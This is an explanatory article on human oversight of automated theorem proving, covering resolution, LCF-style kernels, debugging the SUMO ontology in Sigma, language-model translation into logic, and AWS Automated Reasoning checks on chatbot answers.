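# Human-in-the-loop theorem proving and human oversight of automated reasoning

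## How provers work, and where a person comes in

Human-in-the-loop theorem proving divides logical work between a program and people. The program searches for proofs or checks them. People write down what it may assume, choose what it should prove, help when it gets stuck and interpret the result. Mathematicians use this approach to check difficult proofs, and engineers use it to show that a processor or an operating system does what its designers intended. The division of labour varies widely. *History of Interactive Theorem Proving*, by Harrison, Urban and Wiedijk, describes two extremes, a computer that only checks a detailed proof written by a person and a powerful automatic prover that still takes some human guidance. Oversight matters because a program can easily produce more reasoning than anybody will read, so the people who rely on it need to know which parts they must examine themselves.

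All these systems work on sentences in a formal language, a notation with a grammar so exact that a program can manipulate sentences by their form alone. A knowledge base is a collection of facts and rules in such a language that a prover uses as premises. A formal proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is either a premise or follows from earlier sentences by a fixed rule of inference. Finding a proof is hard, but checking one is usually easy because the checker examines one step at a time.

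An automated theorem prover is a program that searches by itself for a proof of a statement, called the conjecture, from given premises. One well-known example is Vampire, which needs no user interaction once it has started, according to *When Agda met Vampire* (2026). An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver is an automated prover that decides whether some choice of values makes a formula about numbers, arrays and similar data true. Paulson's *Automated Theorem Proving* (2022) describes the technique as an extension of solvers for plain true-or-false logic. To test the claim that x + y exceeds 5 whenever x exceeds 3 and y exceeds 0, a user gives the solver the premises x > 3 and y > 0 together with the negated conclusion, x + y ≤ 5. The solver can return x = 4 and y = 1, which is a counterexample, a case where the premises hold and the conjecture fails.

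A proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover, is a program that checks each step of a formal proof as a person, or more recently an AI system, builds it. Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) and Lean are widely used examples.

The formal statement of a theorem is the machine-readable version of the claim, separate from its proof. A checker that accepts the proof has confirmed that the statement follows from the premises and definitions, but not that it means what the person who wrote it intended. Lean's reference manual tells users to keep these two questions separate. In *Automated reasoning for the working mathematician*, Avigad (2019) recalls that he and his students proved a famous theorem about prime numbers in Isabelle while the library's definition of "prime" was so wrong that no integer satisfied it.

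### Ada, Ben and Cleo

Take a knowledge base with two facts, that Ada is a parent of Ben and that Ben is a parent of Cleo, and one rule:

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\forall z\;\big(\mathrm{parent}(x,y)\wedge\mathrm{parent}(y,z)\rightarrow\mathrm{grandparent}(x,z)\big)$$

In words, a parent of a parent is a grandparent. The notation is first-order logic, in which "for all" and "there exists" range over individual things. Provers like Vampire are built mainly for this logic.

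A person sees at once that Ada is Cleo's grandparent. Vampire and many provers like it reach that conclusion indirectly, by refutation. The prover adds the negation of the conjecture to the premises and tries to derive a contradiction. It first rewrites all these statements as clauses, which are lists of alternatives of which at least one must hold, and then combines them. In the classic method, resolution, "p or q" and "not q, or r" together yield "p or r", and the prover fills in variables wherever this makes two parts match.

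| Step | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | parent(Ada, Ben) | fact |
| 2 | parent(Ben, Cleo) | fact |
| 3 | not parent(x, y), or not parent(y, z), or grandparent(x, z) | rule |
| 4 | not grandparent(Ada, Cleo) | the conjecture, negated |
| 5 | not parent(Ada, y), or not parent(y, Cleo) | 3 and 4, with x = Ada and z = Cleo |
| 6 | not parent(Ben, Cleo) | 1 and 5, with y = Ben |
| 7 | the empty clause | 2 and 6 |

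The empty clause is a list with no alternatives left, so nothing can make it true. Lecture notes from UNSW's *Propositional Logic* (2004) spell out why this settles the matter. If the clauses lead to the empty clause, they can't all be true together. So whenever the premises are true the negated conjecture is false, and the conjecture is true. (Vampire itself uses a refinement of resolution with special treatment for equality, but the principle is the same.)

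The next question is whether Ada is Cleo's ancestor. The prover adds "not ancestor(Ada, Cleo)" and finds no other clause that mentions ancestors. It can derive a few more consequences about parents and grandparents before it runs out of inferences. The answer is obvious to a person only because they know what "ancestor" means, and the prover has no definition of the word. Somebody has to write the missing rule: x is an ancestor of z if x is a parent of z, or if x is a parent of some y who is an ancestor of z. The prover can then complete the refutation. If Ada is not Cleo's ancestor, then Ben isn't either, so Ben is not Cleo's parent, which contradicts a fact.

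Adding the rule "every grandparent is an ancestor" would also have made the query succeed, but the knowledge base would still not imply that Ada is an ancestor of Ben. The prover detects only that the query succeeds, so it cannot distinguish this poorer repair from the good one.

### When the prover returns nothing

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Automated Reasoning* (2001, last revised 2024), a run can end in three ways: the program finds a proof, detects that no proof exists, or runs out of resources. If the user gets no proof, a premise may be missing, the conjecture may be false, or the search may have run out of time before finding a proof that exists.

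A prover cannot tell a missing premise from a false conjecture, because it has only the premises to work from and the conjecture does not follow from them in either case. If the original knowledge base is asked whether Ada is Cleo's *parent*, which nobody means to assert about this family, the prover behaves just as it did with the ancestor query. A person can tell the two cases apart by looking at a counterexample. For the ancestor query, it is a world in which Ada has a child and a grandchild but nobody is anybody's ancestor. That is absurd, so the knowledge base lacks something. For the parent query, it is an ordinary family, so the conjecture was wrong. *The Vampire Diary* (2025) reports that the developers of the prover Vampire have added a search for counterexamples.

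The third cause, lack of time, arises because useless clauses pile up quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a toy problem, proving that something is R given that everything is P or Q, every P is R, and every Q is R. A prover that combines everything with everything needs 21 lines to reach the empty clause and derives the same clause six times. A prover that always continues from its latest result needs eight lines. Research problems take derivations of thousands or hundreds of thousands of steps, and there the choice of strategy can determine whether the prover finds a proof at all. Some strategies gain speed by giving up completeness, the guarantee that the prover can find a proof of anything that follows from the premises. With such a strategy, a proof may still exist even when the search has no new clauses left to derive.

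If the conjecture follows, waiting longer will help, at least in principle. The logician Jacques Herbrand's theorem of 1930 implies that a contradiction in a set of clauses can be found in finitely many steps, so a prover that works systematically through all possible inferences will eventually find it. If the conjecture does not follow, there is no guarantee that the prover will ever finish. Suppose someone asks the repaired knowledge base whether Cleo is an ancestor of Ada. A naive prover can keep combining the ancestor rule with itself, producing a rule about parents of parents of ancestors, then one about parents of parents of parents, and so on through longer and longer clauses, without ever finding a contradiction. A better method would settle this case, since there are only three people to consider. But adding the harmless rule that everybody has a parent makes the list of individuals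 endless, because it then includes Ada's parent, that parent's parent, and so on.

For any single problem of this sort, someone may find a way to stop the search, but Alonzo Church and Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no one method works for all of them. First-order logic can describe computer programs, so a user can write the steps of a program as premises and "the program eventually halts" as the conjecture. A prover that always returned a correct yes or no would then determine whether any given program halts, which Turing had proved no procedure can do. First-order logic is therefore only semi-decidable, meaning that a prover will eventually confirm a conjecture that follows from the premises but may run forever on one that doesn't. When a prover has run for ten minutes without an answer, the user still has little evidence about whether the conjecture follows.

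### One contradiction proves everything

A knowledge base can also prove too much. Suppose a second author, thinking of another Ben, adds the rule that Ben has no children. The knowledge base now contains "Ben is a parent of Cleo" and also implies "Ben is not a parent of Cleo". From the first sentence, it follows that Ben is a parent of Cleo *or* Cleo is her own grandparent, because an "or" needs only one true side. The second sentence rules out Ben being a parent of Cleo, so Cleo is her own grandparent. The same two steps can prove any other sentence.

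Refutation is even faster. The prover negates the query, whatever it is, then derives the empty clause from the two clauses about Ben, without using the negated query. People can therefore check whether a refutation uses the negated query. If it doesn't, it exposes a contradiction in the premises and has no bearing on the query.

Not every search will find the fault, though. One popular strategy, set of support, never combines two premises with each other, because premises are usually consistent and combining them would be wasted effort. A prover that uses this strategy and starts from "Cleo is not her own grandparent" would find no proof and would not detect the contradiction about Ben.

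Proof assistants that let users add axioms can prove false statements if those axioms are inconsistent. Lean's manual gives a two-line example that assumes a falsehood and proves 2 = 5 from it, and warns that Lean cannot check whether new axioms are consistent. Consistency is hard to establish for first-order knowledge bases because first-order logic is semi-decidable. A complete search will eventually find a contradiction if there is one, but may never end if there isn't. A knowledge base can therefore answer many queries sensibly and still contain a contradiction that no search has found yet.

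### Milner's kernel

Real provers are large programs and can themselves contain mistakes. *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (2026) counts about 200 inference rules in the prover Vampire, and a mistake in any of them could make it unsound. A prover or checker is sound if it never accepts a proof of something that does not follow. Unsoundness is worse than incompleteness, because an incomplete prover only misses some truths, while an unsound one can derive false conclusions from true premises.

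The most influential answer to this comes from Robin Milner, a British computer scientist who gave up on full automation. According to *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (Gordon, 2015), Milner wrote an automatic prover at Swansea, tried to verify programs with it, and found that it could not prove the formulas he needed. He concluded that he was more interested in "amplifying human intelligence" than in artificial intelligence. At Stanford he and his colleagues built an interactive system, Stanford LCF (for "logic of computable functions"), in which the user stated a goal and issued commands that split it into subgoals. Users could not extend its fixed set of commands and had to trust them. The system also stored every proof in full, on a machine with roughly one megabyte of memory.

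The successor that Milner built at Edinburgh solved both problems with one idea. Edinburgh LCF came with its own programming language, ML, in which every value has a type, and "theorem" was one of the types. The only ready-made values of that type were axioms, and the only operations that produced new ones were the inference rules of the logic. A user could write any program at all in ML, but if the program returned a value of type "theorem", it must have got there from the axioms by valid steps. The system then had no need to keep the steps. Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, compares it to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out earlier parts of a proof to make room for later ones. (Surveys sometimes date the design to Stanford in 1972. Paulson (2025), in *50 years of proof assistants*, who joined the project's next phase in 1982, is firm that it belongs to Edinburgh LCF, which its makers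 announced in 1975.)

The small piece of code that guards the type is now called the kernel. It checks every inference, and correctness depends on it. The rest of the proof assistant can be complicated, and even buggy, without affecting correctness. Milner's users wrote their search procedures as tactics. A tactic takes a goal and returns a list of subgoals, plus a procedure for turning theorems that prove the subgoals into a theorem that proves the goal. For "Ada is a grandparent of Cleo", a sensible tactic returns the subgoals "Ada is a parent of Ben" and "Ben is a parent of Cleo", with a procedure that applies the grandparent rule to the two results. A careless tactic might reduce "Ada is a grandparent of Ben" to "Ada is a parent of Ben". The subgoal is easy to prove, so the user may think the job is done. But the procedure still has to build the final theorem using inference rules, and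 no sequence of them leads from the knowledge base to the original goal. The procedure either fails or produces a different, true theorem, so the bad tactic wastes the user's time but does no other harm.

Lean follows the same principle with a different mechanism. According to the Lean manual, each tactic must produce a complete proof object, and a minimal kernel only checks these objects. Because Lean keeps the object, other programs can check it again, including an independently developed checker written in another programming language.

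Passing every step through the kernel makes search procedures harder to write and sometimes slow. Gordon noted in 2015 that researchers had been arguing for at least twenty years about whether the added assurance was worth it. PVS, a proof assistant from the research institute SRI, relied instead on powerful built-in algorithms, and proving a theorem with it took less human effort. A compromise is to let a fast prover search without the kernel and check its output afterwards. *Lean on Vampire Proofs*, for example, extends the prover Vampire to write out each step of a finished proof as a small Lean theorem, which Lean then verifies.

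A kernel can be wrong. Gordon built HOL, a descendant of Edinburgh LCF, for reasoning about hardware. Its rules for adding definitions seemed "obviously correct" until two users, Mark Saaltink and Roger Jones, independently noticed that a definition could introduce a contradiction. Side conditions on the rules fixed this, and the logician Andrew Pitts then gave an informal proof that the definitional principles were safe. Some trust is always necessary, and people in the field use "trusted base" to mean everything that must be right for a checked result to be believable, including the kernel, the axioms and the formal statement. According to Lean's manual, users of even its strictest checking procedure must trust that the logic is sound, that no bug affects all the checkers at once, that the surrounding software works and is secure, and that nobody made a mistake in the theorem statement.

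### Where people act

People take part in this process at four points. They write the premises, and they can go wrong there by leaving out a rule or by adding one that conflicts with the others, as in the example of Ada, Ben and Cleo's family. When the library is large, they or their tools also pick the few facts likely to help prove a given goal, a task called premise selection.

People state the goal, and the wording can matter as much for the search as for the meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how a prover named EQP settled whether three particular equations, the Robbins axioms, are enough to define a Boolean algebra. Herbert Robbins, Edward Huntington, Alfred Tarski and many of Tarski's students had failed to answer this question. Mathematicians already knew that it would suffice to show that some x and y satisfy x + y = x. Given this easier goal, EQP completed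 the proof automatically.

People guide the search to very different degrees. A Vampire user sets a time limit and waits. The user of a proof assistant may direct every step, which is slow. One file in Avigad's formal proof of the prime number theorem takes about 4,000 lines to cover five textbook pages, even though it calls Isabelle's automatic tools more than a thousand times. Avigad describes a trade-off that he thinks most people in the field want to escape. Push-button tools have limited scope, while interactive proof can in principle handle anything that mathematicians can state and prove, but at the time it took an inordinate amount of work even for simple results.

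Finally, they judge the prover's result. If it is a proof, they must check whether the formal statement matches what was meant and whether the premises are credible. If it is a counterexample, they must decide whether such a situation could really occur. If the prover returns nothing, they must choose whether to wait, add a premise, propose an intermediate step or drop the conjecture, usually without knowing which of the three causes is responsible.

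## Querying and repairing a common-sense knowledge base: SUMO and Sigma

The knowledge base about Ada's family was small enough to read in full. The Suggested Upper Merged Ontology (SUMO) works on the same principle but is far too large for that. In computing, an ontology is a formal inventory of kinds of things and the relations between them. SUMO is meant to cover the everyday world, with extensions for weather, finance, government, viruses and much else. The first version came out in December 2000. Pease (2003), in *The Sigma Ontology Development Environment*, counted roughly 1,000 terms and 4,000 statements. Pease and Schulz (2022), in *Contradiction Detection and Repair in a Large Theory*, put the size at around 20,000 concepts and 80,000 hand-written statements.

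SUMO is written in SUO-KIF, a notation that puts the relation first and marks variables with a question mark. `(subclass Penguin Bird)` means that every penguin is a bird, `(instance ?X Bird)` means that ?X is a bird, and `=>` means "if ... then".

People work on SUMO in Sigma, a browser-based program. Its term browser lists every statement that contains a given term and links to the other terms in each one. Sigma can also paraphrase statements in English and a few other languages by filling in templates. The template for `part` is "%1 is %n a part of %2", with %n marking where a "not" can go. The paraphrases can give someone who doesn't read logic a rough idea of what the prover will assume.

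Sigma passes queries to an automated prover such as E or Vampire. *Integration of the TPTPWorld into SigmaKEE* (Trac, Sutcliffe and Pease, 2008) shows a query for primary colours, `(instance ?X PrimaryColor)`. The user asks for two answers and sets a time limit, and E returns Red and then Blue, each with a proof. One column of the proof lists the statements, with links back into SUMO, and the other gives each statement's source (the knowledge base, the query or earlier steps). SUMO also classes black and white as primary colours, and a user who disagrees with the answer "Black" can follow the links to the statement responsible.

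### From a draft to a query

Pease and Schulz (2014), in *Knowledge Engineering for Large Ontologies with Sigma KEE 3.0*, compare work on SUMO to programming. A user writes new statements in a text editor and loads the file into Sigma. The user then looks up related terms to see which relations SUMO already has and the order of their arguments, and queries E to check whether the new statements support the conclusions they should. A newer editor checks spelling and syntax as the user writes and can also look for type conflicts.

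For each query, E's control program runs several relevance filters over SUMO. Each filter selects statements that look useful, and a separate copy of E searches only that selection. When one copy finds a proof, or exhausts its selection without finding one, the others stop. In addition to the causes of failure in the previous section, a query can fail because no filter picked a necessary statement that is in SUMO. An exhausted search therefore rules out a proof only from the selected statements.

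When a query yields nothing, the user breaks the expected chain of reasoning into smaller steps and queries each one. If a step fails, the user checks whether SUMO contains the knowledge the step requires, and in the right form. The user then adds what is missing and works back up to the original query.

### An organization without members

Pease and Schulz's 2022 paper prints part of a Vampire proof that an organization called Org1-1 has a member. Leaving out one of the proof's axioms gives a small failure to repair. Suppose the knowledge base contains a fact and a rule:

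```
(instance Org1-1 Organization)

(=> (instance ?G Collection)
    (exists (?M)
        (and (instance ?M SelfConnectedObject)
             (member ?M ?G))))
```

In words, Org1-1 is an organization, and every collection has at least one member, which is a single connected object. The knowledge base also has a general rule that an instance of a class is an instance of every class above it. The user asks:

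```
(exists (?X) (member ?X Org1-1))
```

No proof comes back, so the user tries smaller queries. `(instance Org1-1 Organization)` succeeds at once. To test the rule about collections, the user temporarily adds `(instance Test-1 Collection)` and asks whether Test-1 has a member, which also succeeds. `(instance Org1-1 Collection)` fails. The gap must lie between organizations and collections, and when the user opens Organization in the term browser, no statement there connects the two. The user adds one:

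```
(subclass Organization Collection)
```

The table shows the search before and after the repair. Here m(?G) names the member that the rule guarantees each collection has.

| Step | Clause | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (instance Org1-1 Organization) | fact |
| 2 | not (instance ?G Collection), or (member m(?G) ?G) | rule about collections |
| 3 | not (instance ?Z ?C), or not (subclass ?C ?D), or (instance ?Z ?D) | rule about subclasses |
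| 4 | not (member ?X Org1-1) | the query, negated |
| 5 | not (instance Org1-1 Collection) | 2 and 4 |
| 6 | not (subclass Organization Collection) | 1, 3 and 5 |
| 7 | (subclass Organization Collection) | **added by the user** |
| 8 | the empty clause | 6 and 7 |

Before the repair, the prover reaches step 6 but finds nothing that contradicts it. (Vampire's own proof orders the steps differently and also checks that Organization and Collection are classes.) In this small example, step 6 makes the missing statement almost obvious. In a search over thousands of statements, it would be one of a great many derived clauses, so users work with smaller queries instead.

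The user could also have got an answer by adding that Ann is a member of Org1-1, but the same query about the next organization would have failed. The better repair, however, commits SUMO to the claim that every organization has a member, and someone has to decide whether that holds for, say, a dormant company that exists only on paper.

### Translation and type guards

SUO-KIF goes beyond first-order logic, so Sigma has to translate SUMO before E can use it. Some rules, such as the definition of a transitive relation, have a variable in place of a relation. Sigma replaces each of these rules with a separate copy for every relation that fits. Similarly, it replaces a relation that takes a variable number of arguments with one copy for each number of arguments, up to some limit. These copies help explain why the 80,000 statements had grown to 2,094,675 formulas in the translation that Pease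 and Schulz used in 2022.

Other statements lose their content. SUMO has a rule that the purpose of a measuring device is for someone to measure something with it, and that purpose is written as a sentence inside the rule. Pease and Sutcliffe (2007), in *First Order Reasoning on a Large Ontology*, turned such inner sentences into opaque labels that the prover could match only as a whole. The 2014 version of Sigma removes whatever it cannot express, so a user may see a statement in the browser that the prover never receives.

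SUMO specifies the types of things each relation can take, but in the plain first-order form a variable can stand for anything. Suppose that `part` applies only to physical objects and that a rule makes everything part of itself. The rule's author meant it only for physical objects, but the prover can substitute the number 7 for the variable. It follows that 7 is a physical object, which contradicts another statement that numbers are abstract.

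Pease and Sutcliffe prevent this by adding type guards, extra conditions that restrict each variable to the intended kind of thing. One of their examples is a rule that in any transfer, whoever does the transferring is different from whatever they transfer:

```
(=> (and (instance ?T Transfer)
         (agent ?T ?A)
         (patient ?T ?P))
    (not (equal ?A ?P)))
```

With guards it becomes:

```
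(=> (and (instance ?A Agent)
         (instance ?P Object))
    (=> (and (instance ?T Transfer)
             (agent ?T ?A)
             (patient ?T ?P))
        (not (equal ?A ?P))))
```

The variable ?T needs no guard because the rule already requires it to be a transfer.

Guards can slow the prover down because each one is another condition it must prove. Pease and Sutcliffe measured the effect on 50 queries, using a 2002 version of Vampire with three minutes per query. They tried two ways of handling variables that stand for relations. One was to make copies, as above, and the other was to put a dummy relation called `holds` in front of every statement, which turns the real relation into an ordinary argument. They also tried working out all indirect subclass links in advance.

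| Relation variables | Subclass links in advance | Queries answered without guards | Queries answered with guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| copies | no | 86% | 82% |
| copies | yes | 76% | 82% |
| `holds` | no | 86% | 30% |
| `holds` | yes | 50% | 32% |

Sigma kept the guards, although Pease and Sutcliffe write that guards worsened results in every combination. Their own figures include one exception, in the second row. They also suspected that none of the 50 queries really tested whether guards prevent spurious conclusions, which is their purpose. The success rate is a poor measure of this because a prover can also "answer" a query through a false contradiction.

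### A cyclone, an airstream and the United Nations

Genuine contradictions are harder to deal with. A prover can be asked to derive a contradiction from SUMO alone, without a query, but the theory is so large that the search has no particular place to start. In 2009 the annual competition for automated provers added a division for large theories. Provers there that found no contradiction in a full theory did find contradictions when given a query, because the query narrowed the search to a small set of related statements.

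Pease and Schulz imitate this deliberately. A tool that comes with E generates thousands of small subsets of SUMO, each built around particular terms, and a prover searches each one for a contradiction. In the run they describe, the tool took a few hours on a laptop to produce 45,387 subsets, and Vampire took more than a day to work through them. It found a contradiction with a proof of 120 steps.

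Pease and Schulz summarize the proof roughly as follows. Cyclones are a natural hazard in the Southern Ocean, so at some point there is a cyclone there. A cyclone is a weather system, every weather system has an airstream, an airstream is a region, and every region has something physical in it. SUMO also had this rule about airstreams:

```
(=> (and (instance ?AS AirStream)
         (located ?AIR ?AS))
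    (attribute ?AR Gas))
```

The rule is supposed to make anything located in an airstream a gas. In SUMO, the United Nations is a physical thing, so it could be in an airstream, but it is also a collection, and a collection cannot be a gas.

To find the source of the contradiction, Pease and Schulz used what they call proof ablation. Sigma removes the human-written statements in the proof one at a time and checks whether the prover can still derive the contradiction. The United Nations turned out to be incidental, since any other collection would do, such as the United States Minor Outlying Islands. The cyclones are incidental too, but ablation could not show this, because only the statement about the Southern Ocean gives SUMO an actual airstream, and the contradiction disappears without it. The test therefore can't distinguish a true statement about the weather from the faulty rule, since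 deleting either stops the contradiction. Deleting the principle that every region contains something would also stop it. Choosing among the three takes knowledge of the world that isn't in the proof.

Pease and Schulz decided that `located` should have been `part`. A bird can be located in an airstream without being a gas, whereas a part of an airstream is presumably air. After they changed that word, E and Vampire no longer found the contradiction.

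Their diagnosis may be incomplete. The last line of the rule, as printed, has ?AR where one would expect ?AIR, which may be only a misprint in the paper. But a variable that occurs nowhere else in a rule stands for everything, so the printed rule makes *everything* a gas as soon as anything is located in an airstream. That would explain why the United Nations appears in the proof and why any other collection would work as well. With ?AIR, it follows only that whatever is in the airstream is a gas, and nothing in their summary shows that this thing is a collection. If the error is in SUMO itself, replacing `located` may have hidden the contradiction without removing its cause, and two provers' failure to find it again does not rule this out.

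A repair can also remove too much. Pease's 2003 paper gives a simple example in which birds can fly, penguins cannot, and penguins are birds. Any actual penguin then produces a contradiction. Deleting the rule about birds would solve the problem, but SUMO would no longer imply that a sparrow can fly. Pease proposed an `exception` statement that would make Sigma add "and is not a penguin" to the rule about birds. This keeps the rule for sparrows, though someone still has to identify other exceptions, such as ostriches. The SUMO developers keep about 50 hand-written test queries to detect when a change removes a conclusion that should hold, though Pease and Schulz would like many more.

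Pease and Schulz cannot prove that SUMO is consistent, because it is far too large for programs that search for a model, a situation in which all its statements are true. They find a few contradictions in a typical year, mostly through chains of reasoning too long for earlier provers. They think SUMO has still been useful and accurate, because a contradiction among statements about the weather does not affect a proof that uses none of them. When a refutation uses the negated query, they assume that the other statements it uses are consistent with one another. This is usually reasonable, but the premises of such a proof can still conflict.

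### Competency questions

A handful of tests cannot show how much SUMO covers. Ontology developers assess coverage with competency questions, which a knowledge base ought to be able to answer. In *Evaluating the Competency of a First-Order Ontology*, Álvez, Lucio and Rigau (2015) generated theirs largely automatically from WordNet, a database of English words that SUMO's makers had already matched to SUMO's terms by hand. They tested Adimen-SUMO, a first-order version of about 88% of the axioms in SUMO's top and middle levels, using 3,556 statements that should follow from the ontology and their 3,556 negations, which should not.

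With ten minutes for each, Vampire proved 894 of the statements (25%) and 487 of the negations (14%). It gave no verdict on the rest. (The paper also gives a total of 1,281 proofs, which is a hundred fewer than these two numbers add up to, so at least one of the figures is wrong.)

A proof of a negation shows that something is wrong, but not where. The error may be in SUMO, in the match between an English word and a SUMO term, or in the question itself, since a program composed it. These proofs were short, using about three axioms each on average, and Vampire found 482 of them within one minute.

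By contrast, Vampire had found 478 proofs of the expected statements after one minute, 484 after five and 894 after ten, when the average proof used more than 14 axioms. Anyone watching only the first five minutes would have concluded that extra time was useless.

The test's proofs also left out 6,449 of the ontology's 7,420 axioms (87%). Álvez and colleagues take the variety among the axioms that were used as a sign that their questions were good, but the test could have missed errors in the rest.

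### SUMO in set theory

Some queries fail because the first-order translation omits information needed to answer them. In *Translating SUMO-K to Higher-Order Set Theory*, Brown, Pease and Urban (2023) describe a case where an object belongs to the class of all planets that are earthlike, and the query is whether it is a planet. The answer is obviously yes, but SUO-KIF describes that class using a construction that first-order logic lacks, so the translation had dropped the only useful premise.

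Another of their queries concerns self-employment. If somebody employs themselves, then "employs" cannot be a special case of "uses", because in SUMO nothing uses itself. Proving this requires assuming that "employs" is a special case of "uses" and deriving a contradiction. The older translation made copies of the relevant rule only for pairs of relations that SUMO already links in this way, so it had no copy for the pair assumed here.

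Brown and colleagues translated a large part of SUMO into set theory. Classes become sets, `instance` becomes membership, and `subclass` becomes inclusion. They then proved 23 queries, some slightly modified, interactively in the proof assistant Megalodon. They note as an advantage that a person attempting a proof this way can recognize what is missing from SUMO or from the query. This is the same kind of debugging as in Sigma, except that the person chooses the proof steps.

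From these proofs they extracted 4,880 problems for automated provers, ranging from whole queries to single steps. Each problem came with just the axioms that the interactive proof had used, so the provers did not have to select premises. With a minute per problem, Zipperposition did best, solving 77%. Vampire solved 68%, E 65%, Lash 59% and Leo-III 40%. Most of the whole queries were still too hard. Even the query whether 3 times 4 is 12 yields 100 problems, because set theory builds numbers out of sets. Vampire solved only 39 of those problems. The translation also leaves out statements about time, possibility, obligation and probability, which Brown and colleagues hope to add.

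### Language models as authors

Recent work on SUMO aims to make writing statements faster. *Formalizing Natural Language* (Thompson, Pease and colleagues, 2025) describes a system for people who draft policy documents. The system replaces metaphors with literal wording, simplifies the sentences and uses a language model to translate them into SUO-KIF. Vampire then searches for contradictions between the new statements and the rest of SUMO, and the user can query the result in English. The paper is short and contains no test results. Pease's publication list for 2025 also includes separate papers on the metaphor and simplification steps, and one that applies SUMO to navigation rules.

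Thompson and colleagues (2025) tested the translation step in *Decoupling Formal and Natural Language Token Embeddings in Fine-Tuned Models*. They trained two language models, T5 and Flan-T5, on about six million English sentences with their SUO-KIF translations, which a program had generated from templates. The models kept inventing plausible terms. For example, a model might write BatAnimal instead of SUMO's actual term, BatMammal. Thompson and colleagues suspected that SUMO's terms look so much like English that the models' knowledge of English words interfered. They replaced every term with five random letters during training, so that Historian became AJOFN, and converted the letters back afterwards. On 100 sentences from policy documents, the share of translations with correct syntax and only real terms rose from 4% to 62% for Flan-T5.

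Both models are old and small by current standards, so newer ones might do much better. A more serious limitation is that the test checked only whether a translation was grammatical and all its terms existed, not whether it meant the same as the English sentence. Thompson and colleagues saw little sign that their method improved the meaning. The airstream rule would have passed the test with either `located` or `part`. Vampire can catch such a mistake only if it contradicts something else in SUMO and the search finds the contradiction. A person still has to read the new statements, and a language model can produce them much faster than people can check them.

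### Is it worth the work?

The standard objection to projects like SUMO is that they cost too much and never end. Nirenburg, McShane and colleagues, in *LLMs as Knowledge Workers*, call the expense of building such resources by hand the "knowledge bottleneck". Sowa (2026), in the forum thread *Final reminder for the Launch of the Ontology Summit 2026*, claims that any broad ontology, however good, is obsolescent the day after its authors finish it. Critics can also point out that when SUMO had been in development for some 15 years, Vampire could confirm only a quarter of the statements that Álvez and colleagues expected to follow from most of its general axioms.

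Its defenders reply that every answer comes with a list of the axioms behind it. Nirenburg and colleagues, despite their concern about cost, say hand-built knowledge makes explanation and targeted correction possible, and they see trust as a problem for generative AI. The airstream case largely supports them. Two people started from a 120-step proof and traced a contradiction to a single rule. They changed one word in that rule and left the other statements alone, a more precise correction than anyone can make to what a language model has learned about the weather.

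But an axiom list helps only if the person reading it can spot the errors. The fault in the airstream rule was there for anyone to read, but it went uncorrected until Vampire happened to derive the rule's consequences, and the people who repaired it may have overlooked a second fault on the next line. Traceability also requires an answer to trace, and most of the competency questions got none. As a general store of common sense, SUMO has not overcome the objection. The case for writing rules by hand is stronger in a narrow field, where one person can know all the rules and a wrong answer has serious consequences. Sowa himself accepts that an ontology can be complete if it serves one particular purpose.

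## Rules extracted from documents: Amazon's Automated Reasoning checks

A company's leave policy is a narrow field of this kind, and the company has already written its rules in English. Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services (AWS), uses a language model to turn such a document into logical rules, which had to be written by hand for SUMO. An SMT solver then checks a chatbot's answers against the rules. The service is part of Bedrock, the AWS platform for building applications on language models, and became generally available in August 2025. AWS offers "mathematically rigorous guarantees" in *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025).

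### From a document to rules

*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by the service's developers An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how the service extracts rules one passage at a time. A language model picks out the statements it can formalize, declares variables for them and writes the rules. If a rule has faulty syntax, the model gets the error message and tries again. The service then merges variables with similar descriptions and pools the rules. A 274-page document produced 1,467 rules and 1,968 variables.

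Each variable has a name, a type (true or false, a number, or one of a fixed list of values) and a description in English. The rules are in SMT-LIB, a standard notation for SMT solvers that puts the operator first:

```
(=> (and isFullTime (> tenureMonths 12))
    eligibleForParentalLeave)
```

In words, a full-time employee with more than 12 months of service is eligible for parental leave. The rules contain no "for all" or "there exists", so each check concerns a single case, such as one employee. The solver therefore avoids the endless searches that can occur in first-order provers, although it can still fail on difficult arithmetic.

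Someone who knows the policy should then review the rules. AWS's *Create your Automated Reasoning policy* describes a "fidelity report" that breaks the document into numbered statements and links the rules to the statements that support them. The model may have missed a statement that has no linked rules, or made up a rule that has no supporting statement. The links let the handbook's author check the extraction without reading logic. A second report lists conflicting rules, unused variables and groups of rules that have no variable in common.

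The reviewer also tests the policy, and AWS's *Test an Automated Reasoning policy* recommends two kinds of test. In the first, the service generates a situation that the rules permit, and the reviewer decides whether it could really occur. This involves no translation from English, so a situation that couldn't occur points to a faulty rule. In the second, the reviewer writes a question, a possible answer and the verdict the service should return, which tests the translation as well.

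If a test fails, the reviewer can edit the rules directly or describe the problem in English and approve the changes the service proposes. Since June 2026, the service can also work out by itself which changes would make the failing tests pass, according to AWS's *Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails add new policy refinement workflows* (2026). These changes need careful reading because a bad rule can also pass the tests, as the poorer repair to Ada's family did.

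### Seven verdicts

Once the company puts the rules into use, several language models independently translate each question and answer into premises (what the user has said about the case) and claims (what the chatbot asserts). The solver checks whether the translations mean the same thing. The confidence score is the share that agree, and the company sets the minimum score. An and colleagues used three translations and by default required all three to agree.

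The solver then checks whether the premises are compatible with the rules. If they are, it uses refutation to test whether the claim or its negation follows.

| Verdict | Meaning | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| VALID | The claim follows from the rules and premises. | Look for parts of the text that the service did not translate, then send the answer. |
| INVALID | The claim contradicts the rules, given the premises. | Read the rules cited. Rewrite the answer or, if it was right, correct the rule or the translation. |
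| SATISFIABLE | The claim could be true or false. | Compare the two situations supplied, one of each kind, to find the missing condition. |
| IMPOSSIBLE | The premises conflict with each other or with the rules. | Check the question for a contradiction, then look for conflicting rules. |
| TRANSLATION_AMBIGUOUS | Too few translations agree. | Compare the readings, then improve the variables or ask the user what they meant. |
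| TOO_COMPLEX | The text or the rules exceed the processing limits. | Shorten the text or split up the rules. |
| NO_TRANSLATIONS | Some or all of the text fits none of the variables. | Add variables, or treat the text as off-topic. |

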